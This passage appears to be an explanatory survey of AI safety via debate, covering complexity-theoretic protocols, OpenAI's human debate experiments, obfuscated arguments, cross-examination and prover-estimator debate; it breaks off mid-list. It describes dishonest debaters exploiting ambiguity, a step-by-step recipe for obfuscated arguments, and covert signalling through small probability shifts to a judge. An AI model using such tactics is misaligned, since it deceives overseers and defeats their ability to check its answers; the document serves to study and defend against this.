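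During training, only the judge's question goes to a person, so each debate needs at most one human judgment, although training requires many debates. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the models still debate after training, but without human judges. People trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When people disagree about a step

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so one person's answer cannot show that Alice was wrong. In a second protocol, Alice gives the probability of each answer, and the two debaters jointly sample the answers from those probabilities.

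1. Alice estimates how likely a person is to say yes. For example, she might say that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the transcript records a yes. Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so it records that the study is flawed.
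4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her estimate, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the transcript decides the debate.

The combined number is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, so neither debater can control the result alone. This prevents Alice from making up a hundred coin tosses that all came up heads.

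Errors too small for Bob to dispute could still add up over a million steps, so the theorem limits how sensitive the computation can be. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing every probability by at most *δ* changes the probability of a final yes by less than *Kδ*.

Suppose the final answer is the majority of a million independent judgments, each with a 70% chance of being yes. The majority is almost certain to be yes until these probabilities have fallen by nearly 20 percentage points, so *K* = 5 is enough. A contract that passes only if all 1,000 clauses are approved is much more sensitive. If the chance of approval falls from 99.99% to 99.9% per clause, the contract's chance of passing falls from 90% to 37%, so *K* has to be in the hundreds.

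The theorem assumes that carrying out the instructions once gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The judge then decides correctly with probability at least 3/5, and taking the majority of about 130 debates would raise this to 99%. The number of human judgments per debate grows with *K*² but does not depend on *T*.

Even with *K* = 1, however, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments on the disputed step, because the judge has to test Alice's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. People could do the whole million-step computation with at most a million judgments. With these constants, the protocol saves human effort only on computations that need well over 20 million judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized the theorem in Lean, using somewhat different constants.

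Alice can also misuse the judge's tolerance for small errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a debater who wins honestly but covertly conveys extra information. In the paper's example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while hinting that neglected maintenance is to blame. If she shifts each probability by less than a quarter of the judge's tolerance, her chance of winning barely changes. But the information these shifts convey grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it levels off.

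Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* steps. With *W* = 10,000, he could expose a consistent shift about 100 times smaller than the smallest he could expose at a single step, but the judge would have to check all 10,000 steps.

### Arguments nobody can write out, and judges with blind spots

The protocol works only if Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether this is a serious restriction. Human judgment and an AI model's work are both computations, so the human-judgeable version of an argument should be at most polynomially longer than the model's own. That can still be far too long. If the length grew with the cube of the model's step count, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. To justify a shortcut learned in training, a model might have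 to go through its whole training dataset.

Alice could instead write a short argument in large steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes. But then the argument might contain an error that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) points out that doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by not using such recursion. Every step is small enough for Bob to check by himself. Li and colleagues note that, as a result, the protocol solves a more limited class of problems.

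Letting a debater choose the step also makes a judge's consistent errors more dangerous. Suppose a judge consistently rejects one correct step in a thousand. Checking one random step of a flawless transcript would give the wrong result 0.1% of the time. But a transcript of a million steps would include about 1,000 that this judge wrongly rejects, and a dishonest Bob who knows one of them can win every time by challenging it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such biases as a problem for future research when they presented the work in 2024.

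### Reading a few random bits of a debate

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge has to read the number of the step Bob challenges, which takes 20 bits if there are a million steps. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a judge can decide after reading a constant number of bits, however long the debate is. They compare the judge to a voter who has time for only a few random sound bites from a candidates' debate.

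In a probabilistically checkable debate system, Alice claims the answer is yes, Bob claims it is no, and they take turns writing on a shared record. The judge then tosses a number of coins proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, and reads a constant number of bits at places chosen by the coins. If the answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that makes the judge always accept. If it is no, Bob has a strategy that keeps the chance of acceptance to at most 1/2. A PCP is the special case in which only Alice writes. Under these limits, PCPs decide exactly the problems in NP, and debates with Bob decide exactly those in PSPACE.

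A judge who read a few random moves of an ordinary formula game would learn almost nothing, because the result depends on all the moves together. Condon and colleagues solve this in two stages. In the first, the judge may read a few whole messages. Each message contains a tree of partial games, with the writer's reply to every valid challenge the opponent has made so far. The last trees from Alice and Bob have exactly one line of play in common. If that line assigns a value to every variable, the judge checks the formula with those values to see who won.

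A losing player might try to stall to keep this line from reaching the end. If so, the judge picks an earlier pair of messages at random and checks whether they are consistent with the final ones. With *n* variables and *g* messages, a false claim passes with probability at most 2(*n* − 1)/(*g* − 3). For 100 variables, this bound is just below 1/2 with about 400 messages and 1% with about 20,000.

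In the second stage, the judge reads individual bits instead of whole messages. Both players write their moves in a redundant code, and Alice ends the debate with a collection of PCPs, one for each possible outcome of the judge's coin tosses. Each PCP certifies that the judge would have accepted after reading the selected messages in full. If Bob tries to sabotage this by encoding his moves badly, Alice can instead prove that one of the selected moves is badly encoded. The judge reads a few bits of one PCP and of the moves it refers to.

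This construction makes debates much longer, partly because players keep repeating earlier moves. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* avoids the repetition by using codes designed for conversations over a noisy line. The new debate is only slightly longer than the size of the circuit that judges the original one. The codes also make the debate "stable", meaning that if Alice's claim is false, Bob can ensure that she would lose even if someone changed a small fraction of the record. Random reading can therefore detect a false claim, as it does with a PCP, where a false proof contains many errors.

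The same kind of debate can work with even simpler judges. Gezer (2026) proves in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* that a judge with fixed memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can decide any problem in P, with an error probability as small as desired.

### Counting every bit the judge reads

Condon and colleagues count only the bits that the judge reads from the debate, so the judge can read the whole question without adding to the count. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits that the judge reads from the question. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits from the question and the debate that a judge must read to be sure of the right answer.

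When the debaters walk down a circuit from its output to an input, the number of bits grows with the number of levels, so a circuit with 100,000 levels takes 100,001 bits. The transcript method needs far fewer bits for deep circuits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's gate and three more for its value and inputs. A circuit with *s* gates takes at most ⌈log₂ *s*⌉ + 3 bits.

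If the inputs are human judgments, at most two of those 23 bits require asking a person. Most of the bits the judge reads give the location of the challenged step. In Condon's system, the judge's coin tosses supply the locations, so a constant number of bits is enough. But that system fails for some human judgments, and it needs redundant encoding, whereas Bob's challenge works on an ordinary transcript.

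Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same method to reduce how much the judge reads in other debates. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob names a gate that is wrong. A judge whose calculation takes *m* gates then reads only log₂ *m* + 3 bits. So every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*. If we allow hints of polynomial length that depend only on the length of the question, the problems that a judge can decide by reading this few bits are exactly those in PSPACE.

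Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is the minimum when every bit of the question matters, but the actual number depends on the judge's calculation. If that calculation took *n*³ gates, the method would use 63 bits. Randomness can lower the minimum only slightly. A judge who may err a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit question.

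It would be hard to prove that any specific problem in NP needs much more than the minimum. A proof that a problem needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, and the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice also has to know the judge's calculation to write it out, which she could not do if the judge were a person or a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much such a judge would have to read, and whether debates between real language models come close to the logarithmic bound.

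## OpenAI's human debates: fixed answers and flaws nobody could find

Debate's guarantees depend on an honest debater who can find the false step and show it to the judge. In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing this with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup* (2020) and compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If we pay the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, we encourage lazy and wrong answers. Training a model with superhuman knowledge of physics on laypeople's ratings would probably do the same. But if two competing physicists can lead a layperson to the right answer under some set of rules, similar rules might work for training models.

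In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One had to defend the correct answer honestly, while the other could use any means to defend a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high so that honesty would have a systematic advantage, not just a statistically detectable one.

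The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed the right answer but nobody could explain it, and they didn't expect debate to work without an explanation.

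### Evasive debaters and stricter rules

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

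The dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of an argument. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down into claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer.

The team responded with a fixed format. Both debaters support their answers with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and a dishonest debater could use that choice to stall. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a later rule that deducts a few points from a debater for making the choice. An honest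 debater who knows where the mistake is regains the points by winning, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

The debate rules also had to stop rewarding overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, that debater looks more accurate 98% of the time. The revised rules replace a simple win or loss with a score. The honest debater loses a little when the claim turns out true and gains far more when it turns out false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

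### Claims that changed their meaning

The stricter format made another problem more visible. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and chose the meaning only after seeing which claim the opponent attacked.

In the iceberg debate, for example, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. To defend the claim about displacement, the debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, whose displacement does increase, although water need not spill over as a result. To defend the claim about spilling, the debater counted the air as part of the iceberg. An increase in their combined displacement would make water spill over, but there is no such increase. Each round covered only one claim, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch reliably.

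The same trick works in the prime-counting game. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater splits the total into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, the count of two is correct, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the count is wrong because 7 is the only prime in it.

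Barnes first considered making debaters write down at the start every claim they might later need. She told Filan this was hopeless because an opponent could take the debate in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested the solution of asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

### Questioning a saved copy

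Under this rule, called cross-examination, the system saves a copy of the model whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has only the information the debater had at the time, so it cannot determine which meaning would now be most useful.

In the prime-counting example, the honest debater asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the honest debater attacks the addition, and if it says no, the honest debater attacks the count. Because the copy might answer at random, the rules let the questioner ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copies are equally likely to say yes or no, ten tries will produce both answers 99.8% of the time, and the questioner can show the judge the contradiction.

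The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time until a debater quotes an answer. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" differently, for a debate in which one side writes out a computation and the other challenges a step.)

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team used substitutes. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, they could go back to the original statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. Another substitute puts the question to a teammate who has read only the debate up to that statement. Barnes and Christiano say this encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean.

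The human debates therefore tested only an approximation of the rule. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but thought it might make training unstable. A dishonest debater needs its saved copies to agree with each other without the opponent being able to predict their answers, yet the opponent may be a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams, where teammates must make the same move but all the players are copies of one another and no team can communicate in secret. They think such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

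### Why fixed answers extend the reach to NEXP

A saved copy behaves like a fixed written proof, without anyone having to write it down, because its answer to one question cannot depend on what the judge or the opponent asks elsewhere. Saved copies therefore let debate handle some problems outside PSPACE, the limit for ordinary debate.

The halving debate about a long computation works only if the program's memory fits into a message. If the memory is exponentially large, Alice can only summarize the state at the midpoint, and many different states fit her summary. She can then assume one state if Bob disputes the first half and another if he disputes the second, as the debater did with "the iceberg". With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for any bit of the memory at any step of the computation. He narrows the dispute to one faulty step and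 shows the judge the few bits involved.

NEXP also includes problems where Alice has to find an exponentially long solution. Suppose a short program specifies which pairs of 2¹⁰⁰ towns are joined by a road, and Alice claims that there is a round trip that visits every town once. She could never write out the route, but a saved copy of her can give the town at any position.

1. Bob looks for a flaw in the route that the copy's answers describe. Either two neighboring positions have towns with no road between them, or the same town appears at two positions. If there is no such flaw, all 2¹⁰⁰ positions hold different towns, so the route visits every town.
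2. Bob asks one saved copy about the first of the two positions and another about the second.
3. The judge reads the two positions and the two towns, which takes 400 bits, and checks whether the towns are the same or uses the program to check for a road.

If Alice could hear both questions before answering, she could name any two towns with a road between them and never lose. Separate copies of Alice can't coordinate like this unless they have already agreed on a route. If no round trip exists, every route they could agree on has a flaw that Bob could find.

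Unlike a PCP, the route needs no redundant encoding, because Bob can point to the flaw. But to do so, Bob must predict Alice's answers and find the flaw among 2¹⁰⁰ positions, which only a debater with unlimited computing power could do. The next difficulty in the human debates came from assuming that debaters have such power.

### A physics argument with a flaw nobody could find

In one practice debate, Barnes played both sides. The question was whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes than from the other. She was confident that, without friction, it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet the dishonest side could make this argument:

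- Water squirts farther from one pipe, because:
  - Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
  - The pressure is higher in that pipe, because:
    - By the Bernoulli principle, pressure at a given height is lower where a fluid flows faster.
    - Applying the principle to these pipes suggests a higher pressure in one of them.

Barnes was fairly sure something in this tree was wrong, but she could not say what. The honest side could have presented the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. But debate is supposed to settle a question by checking one small claim, because a judge who doesn't understand physics may be unable to compare two whole arguments.

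The pipe argument is short, so a better physicist might have found the flaw. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought dishonest debaters could construct arguments with hidden flaws for all the physics questions they had been studying. They call these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which of the argument's many steps contain the few errors.

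### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The factors are not publicly known, but a quick test shows that the number is not prime. The debaters argue whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs the test and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, and the honest debater is supposed to say which.

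The example needs a small correction, because a product of two different primes always has one factor below its square root and one above, which would tell the honest debater which claim to attack. The difficulty appears if the dishonest debater claims only that there are no factors up to the square root, which is enough to show that a number is prime. With a suitable *X*, the smaller factor is then equally likely to lie in either part of the range. An honest debater who could reliably choose the right part could keep halving the range and soon find the factor.

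The honest debater cannot do this, so each choice is a guess with a 50% chance of being right. After 20 rounds, the chance that the debate is still in the part with the factor is about one in a million.

The dishonest debater can respond to the honest proof in the same way, by saying that it has a mistake in an unknown place. In both cases, one side presents a long argument and the other says it probably contains an error. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

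Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They expect other cases to be harder to tell apart, and note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

The recipe doesn't require the dishonest debater to know where the argument goes wrong:

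1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, and repeat.

Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic how this spreads out the error. Let *F* be the false answer. The debater picks three unrelated statements, *A*, *B* and *C*, each with a 50% chance of being true. *A* and "*A* implies *F*" together support *F*. The debater then uses *B* to defend *A*, and *C* to defend "*A* implies *F*". This gives a tree with four leaves. An "implies" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one leaf is false in every case:

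| If *A* is | and | the only false leaf is |
|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* |
| true | *C* is true | *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) |

Each case has a probability of 1/4, so someone who doesn't know whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true has no reason to suspect one leaf more than another. Every further level doubles the number of leaves, so after ten levels the tree has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false. An informed opponent could reach the false leaf in ten choices, but this opponent has to guess each time and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, the same as if the judge picked a leaf at random.

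Approximate knowledge can leave the honest debater in the same position. Suppose both debaters know how many primes are in a large range, but can only estimate how many are in each part of it. The dishonest debater adds eight to the total and splits the excess evenly at each step. After ten halvings, there are 1,024 small ranges with about eight errors among them. In the first few rounds, the excess in each part is too small, given the uncertainty of the estimates, for the honest debater to tell which part is wrong. If the honest debater has to guess every time, the debate reaches an error less than 1% of the time.

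### When an argument can still be trusted

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long, and a few errors can make them fail, but both can be true of honest arguments too. When they wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, one tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favor the honest side.

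Small doubts like these can add up to a large one. If an opponent gave each of 30 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%. The judge would have to reject a conclusion that depended on all 30 claims, despite seeing no clear mistake by the opponent.

An obfuscated argument may also differ from the debater's real reasons for an answer, but honest debaters sometimes have to depart from their own reasoning too. An expert who relies on concepts and shortcuts that experience has shown to work may have to replace them with many small steps that a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with a written argument of reasonable length that gives a layperson the same confidence.

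The researchers conclude that we can trust an argument only if someone exploring it at random would find a flaw if there were one. They would if the argument is small enough to search, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong. In a large argument where every step must be right, a debater who doesn't know where to look is no more likely to find a flaw than someone checking steps at random.

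Li and colleagues later proved a formal version of this. In their model, an honest Bob and the judge see the whole tree but can learn whether a leaf is true only by querying human judgment, with a separate query for each leaf. If all 1,024 leaves have to be true, Bob and the judge need at least 820 queries to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 10% or less. The result would not apply if Bob had another way to locate the error.

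### Why limited debaters bring the reach down to MA

Barnes and Christiano expected real debaters to have limited computing power, but they had hoped that models with clever internal representations could still guide a judge through arguments too large for anyone to write out. They came to see this as too optimistic. They wrote that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, where the verifier makes a randomized check of one written message.

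Suppose Alice writes out her whole argument and Bob can reliably find any flaw in polynomial time, perhaps using random choices. The judge could then run Bob's search on Alice's message, so Bob's part of the debate would amount to a randomized check of a written proof. If Bob has no efficient way to find a flaw, his silence is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

A reader of the 2020 post proposed a debate of this kind, in which both debaters first write detailed arguments that the judge can understand, then quote passages that contain contradictions or lack support. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but works only for arguments short enough to write down.

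Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. This would still save human effort, as the written transcript in doubly-efficient debate does. But limited debaters lose the ability to establish conclusions whose full arguments are far too long to write or search.

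### Separate oracles for people and models

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formalizes the problem by representing human judgment and the model's knowledge as separate oracles. The human oracle, *H*, answers yes, no or "don't know". The debater oracle, *D*, has the same options but can answer more questions. Each answer from *D* has a longer explanation that uses only questions a person can judge. The post assumes that a known program can produce these explanations.

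Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps with the help of *D*, and explaining each step to a person would take another 1,000 steps. The full explanation would have a million steps. A recursive debate tries to avoid writing it:

1. Alice writes the 1,000-step version.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands only that step into 1,000 smaller ones.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it with at most one query to *H*.

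Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third layer of the same size, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

The saving disappears if Alice pretends to know things she doesn't. She can build an argument out of questions to which *D* would answer "don't know", and give a definite answer to each. If one of the 1,000 answers is wrong, she and Bob may both be unable to tell which. Bob then has to examine all 1,000 expansions, which again takes a million steps. Alice can do this with RSA-2048 by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming to know that none of them contains a factor.

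### Testing the debater with planted problems

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two primes of his own, so he knows the answer, and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about the factors of the product. If the copy falsely claims that a range is empty, he can continue the debate on that question and win. If it answers "don't know", he has to go back and choose a step from Alice's original argument.

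For this to work, Bob must be able to create problems together with hidden answers, which the post calls trapdoors. Alice must also be unable to tell the planted problems from the ones that come up in the debate. Otherwise, she could bluff on the real ones and answer "don't know" on the planted ones.

Some kinds of problems do not allow planting. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a short output in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose the problem gives a random *x* and asks for a *w* such that hashing the two together produces a fixed output, such as all zeros. Bob could plant such a problem only by solving it himself. But planting is easy if each problem specifies its own required output along with *x*. Bob picks *x* and *w*, hashes them and uses the result as the required output. Without knowing *w*, Alice cannot tell this output from a random one.

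The post also considers a condition that would always allow planting. For every kind of problem that asks for a solution that passes some check, the opposite problem, which asks for one that fails it, would have to be about as common. Bob could then write down any attempted solution, run the check, and pose whichever problem it solves.

However, this condition could require an honest Alice to solve problems that are too hard. On a road map, an algorithm can quickly decide whether there is a route of at most 100 miles between two towns. The opposite problem, finding a route of more than 100 miles that never visits the same place twice, is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Alice could therefore be honest about short routes and still fail the test because she can't find long ones.

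A reader raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy could always answer "don't know", even when Bob's problem looks exactly like the real one. According to the reply, these refusals should count against Alice if the two problems are known to be similarly difficult, but nobody knew how to state this assumption in a useful form. Later protocols, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach.

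### The same problem in amplification

Amplification trees can fail in the same way, even without debaters. A reply in the discussion of the 2020 post describes the counterpart of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer.

Suppose a person looks for the smaller factor of RSA-2048 by splitting the search into a million ranges and asking the model whether each range contains it. A model that always says no is right about 999,999 of them. The person combines the answers correctly but wrongly concludes that the number is prime. A tree that shows in small steps why a different number is prime might look just as good. In general, telling a good tree from a bad one could require examining the entire tree, since a random audit would almost never reach the false answer.

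In amplification, the person and the model can make this mistake without intending to deceive, since the person only has to choose such a decomposition by accident. In debate, the dishonest side has a reason to look for one.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Barnes described the evidence as weak. She told Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the human debates, and that the team had not robustly shown that people can build obfuscated arguments in general. They had written a number of them and judged that a practiced debater could probably produce more. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The flaws may have been hard to find only for this small group of debaters.

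An expert might also find some of these arguments suspicious. Barnes said that in mechanics she might notice that a debater was using forces where an argument about energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which approach was reasonable. The debaters could argue about whether an argument is obfuscated, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that kind of suspicion is hard to justify to a judge in small steps.

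A reader of the 2024 post suspected that obfuscation is often difficult because the debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves without contradicting earlier claims. Factoring happens to make this easy. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether something prevents it.

The reply was that weak forms are probably common. For example, when asked for the best possible plan, Alice may offer the best one she has found, knowing that more work would produce a better one. Bob can usually expose this if he gets more time or computing power than Alice. Factoring is different because a search may reveal nothing until it finds the factor. A general solution would have to show that problems like this always have additional structure that a debate could exploit.

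## Debate over claims that survive a few errors

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a very large argument only if many of its steps would have to be wrong before its conclusion was wrong. Two later protocols build this condition into the rules of debate. In both, Bob can defeat a false argument without knowing where its flaw is. But Alice can reliably defend only conclusions that survive a few errors.

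### Betting against Bob's probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes a form of debate in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. In ordinary debate, he has to name the claim that is wrong. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his estimates is off. She can't do this reliably if neither of them can find the flaw in her argument.

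Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward to the extent that his probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, here one for each paper.
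3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, so he can express beliefs such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. A trusted random process draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule, here a majority vote, combines them into 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, she scores this result minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she scores the reverse.
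5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice scores the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Until the last step, the scoring compares Bob's estimates only with each other, so each debate needs just one human judgment. If the human judge needs to see part of a proof, a copy of Alice that knows nothing about the debate supplies it. As with the saved copies in cross-examination, this stops Alice from adapting the proof to the question.

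### Why small errors must not grow too fast

An honest Alice must be able to expose a lying Bob. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, so the claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 60%. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the papers, the majority always comes out as yes, which shows that he was off by 40 percentage points.

To avoid this, he has to make the majority fail 40% of the time. At least 17 of the 66 supporting papers would have to be wrong to change the majority, so his best option is to assume a 40% chance that a random 17 of them are all wrong. His probability for each paper is then off by 0.4 × 17/66, or about 10 percentage points. Alice picks one of the 66 papers, and the person confirms that it supports the claim.

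Bob's error has shrunk by a factor of about four, so the rules quadruple the stakes at each new level. Alice therefore gains about as much from an error of 10 points on a paper as from an error of 40 points on the claim, and Bob gains nothing by hiding his lie one level down.

This works only if the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probabilities of its parts cause an error of at most *ρε* in the probability of its conclusion. In the example, *ρ* is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, *ρ* would be 50. Bob could then be off by 40 points on the claim while being off by only 0.8 points on each paper. With stakes that rise fourfold, he would gain by lying.

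A July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem. The new definition measures errors in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the earlier one used probabilities conditional on the previous answers.

### A liar who doesn't know where the flaw is

Stability protects an honest Alice, but Bob can counter a dishonest Alice without it. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program written as one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

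Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 99 claims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would be right one time in 99. In this version, he can give each claim a probability of 98/99 and specify that exactly one is false. This is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't gain from the comparison. She could instead pick a claim and say that his probability for it is too low. She would gain 1/99 if the claim is true, which happens 98 times in 99, and lose 98/99 if it is false, so on average she would gain nothing.

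The soundness theorem generalizes this example. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth on average, with limited extra computation. However, the bound on his work grows with 4^*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims, because he may have to represent a probability for every combination of answers. For 99 papers, this factor is about 4 × 10⁵⁹, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

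The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find this Bob. It improves his probabilities step by step, comparing them with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK AI Security Institute, describes exponential time as probably necessary in general and includes the open question of which natural assumptions would allow a faster method.

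### Correct on average, at one kind of equilibrium

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob's from it by playing Alice against herself. The guarantee therefore concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. If Alice leads, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly at every such equilibrium, provided that almost all the questions have stable arguments and she knows the answers to the subclaims.

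The result holds on average over the questions used in training, so Alice may still be wrong about a particular question. The outcome of a single debate is only weak evidence about who was right. An honest Alice earns about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) per debate, where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256 of the highest stake, so training has to detect a small difference in average reward.

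Language models learned very little in the first attempt to train them with this protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models with one, three and eight billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages, while larger models judged the final subclaims. They updated the estimator five times for each update of the prover, roughly as the theory recommends. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behavior hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

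Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the protocol. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test arguments with hidden flaws. The experiment does show that a reward scheme can have an honest equilibrium that training fails to reach.

### Too sensitive, or wrong somewhere

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with no probability estimates and no scoring of bets.

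1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into subclaims and says whether each is true. A combining rule that everyone accepted beforehand must turn these answers into her answer to the question, or she loses.
3. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
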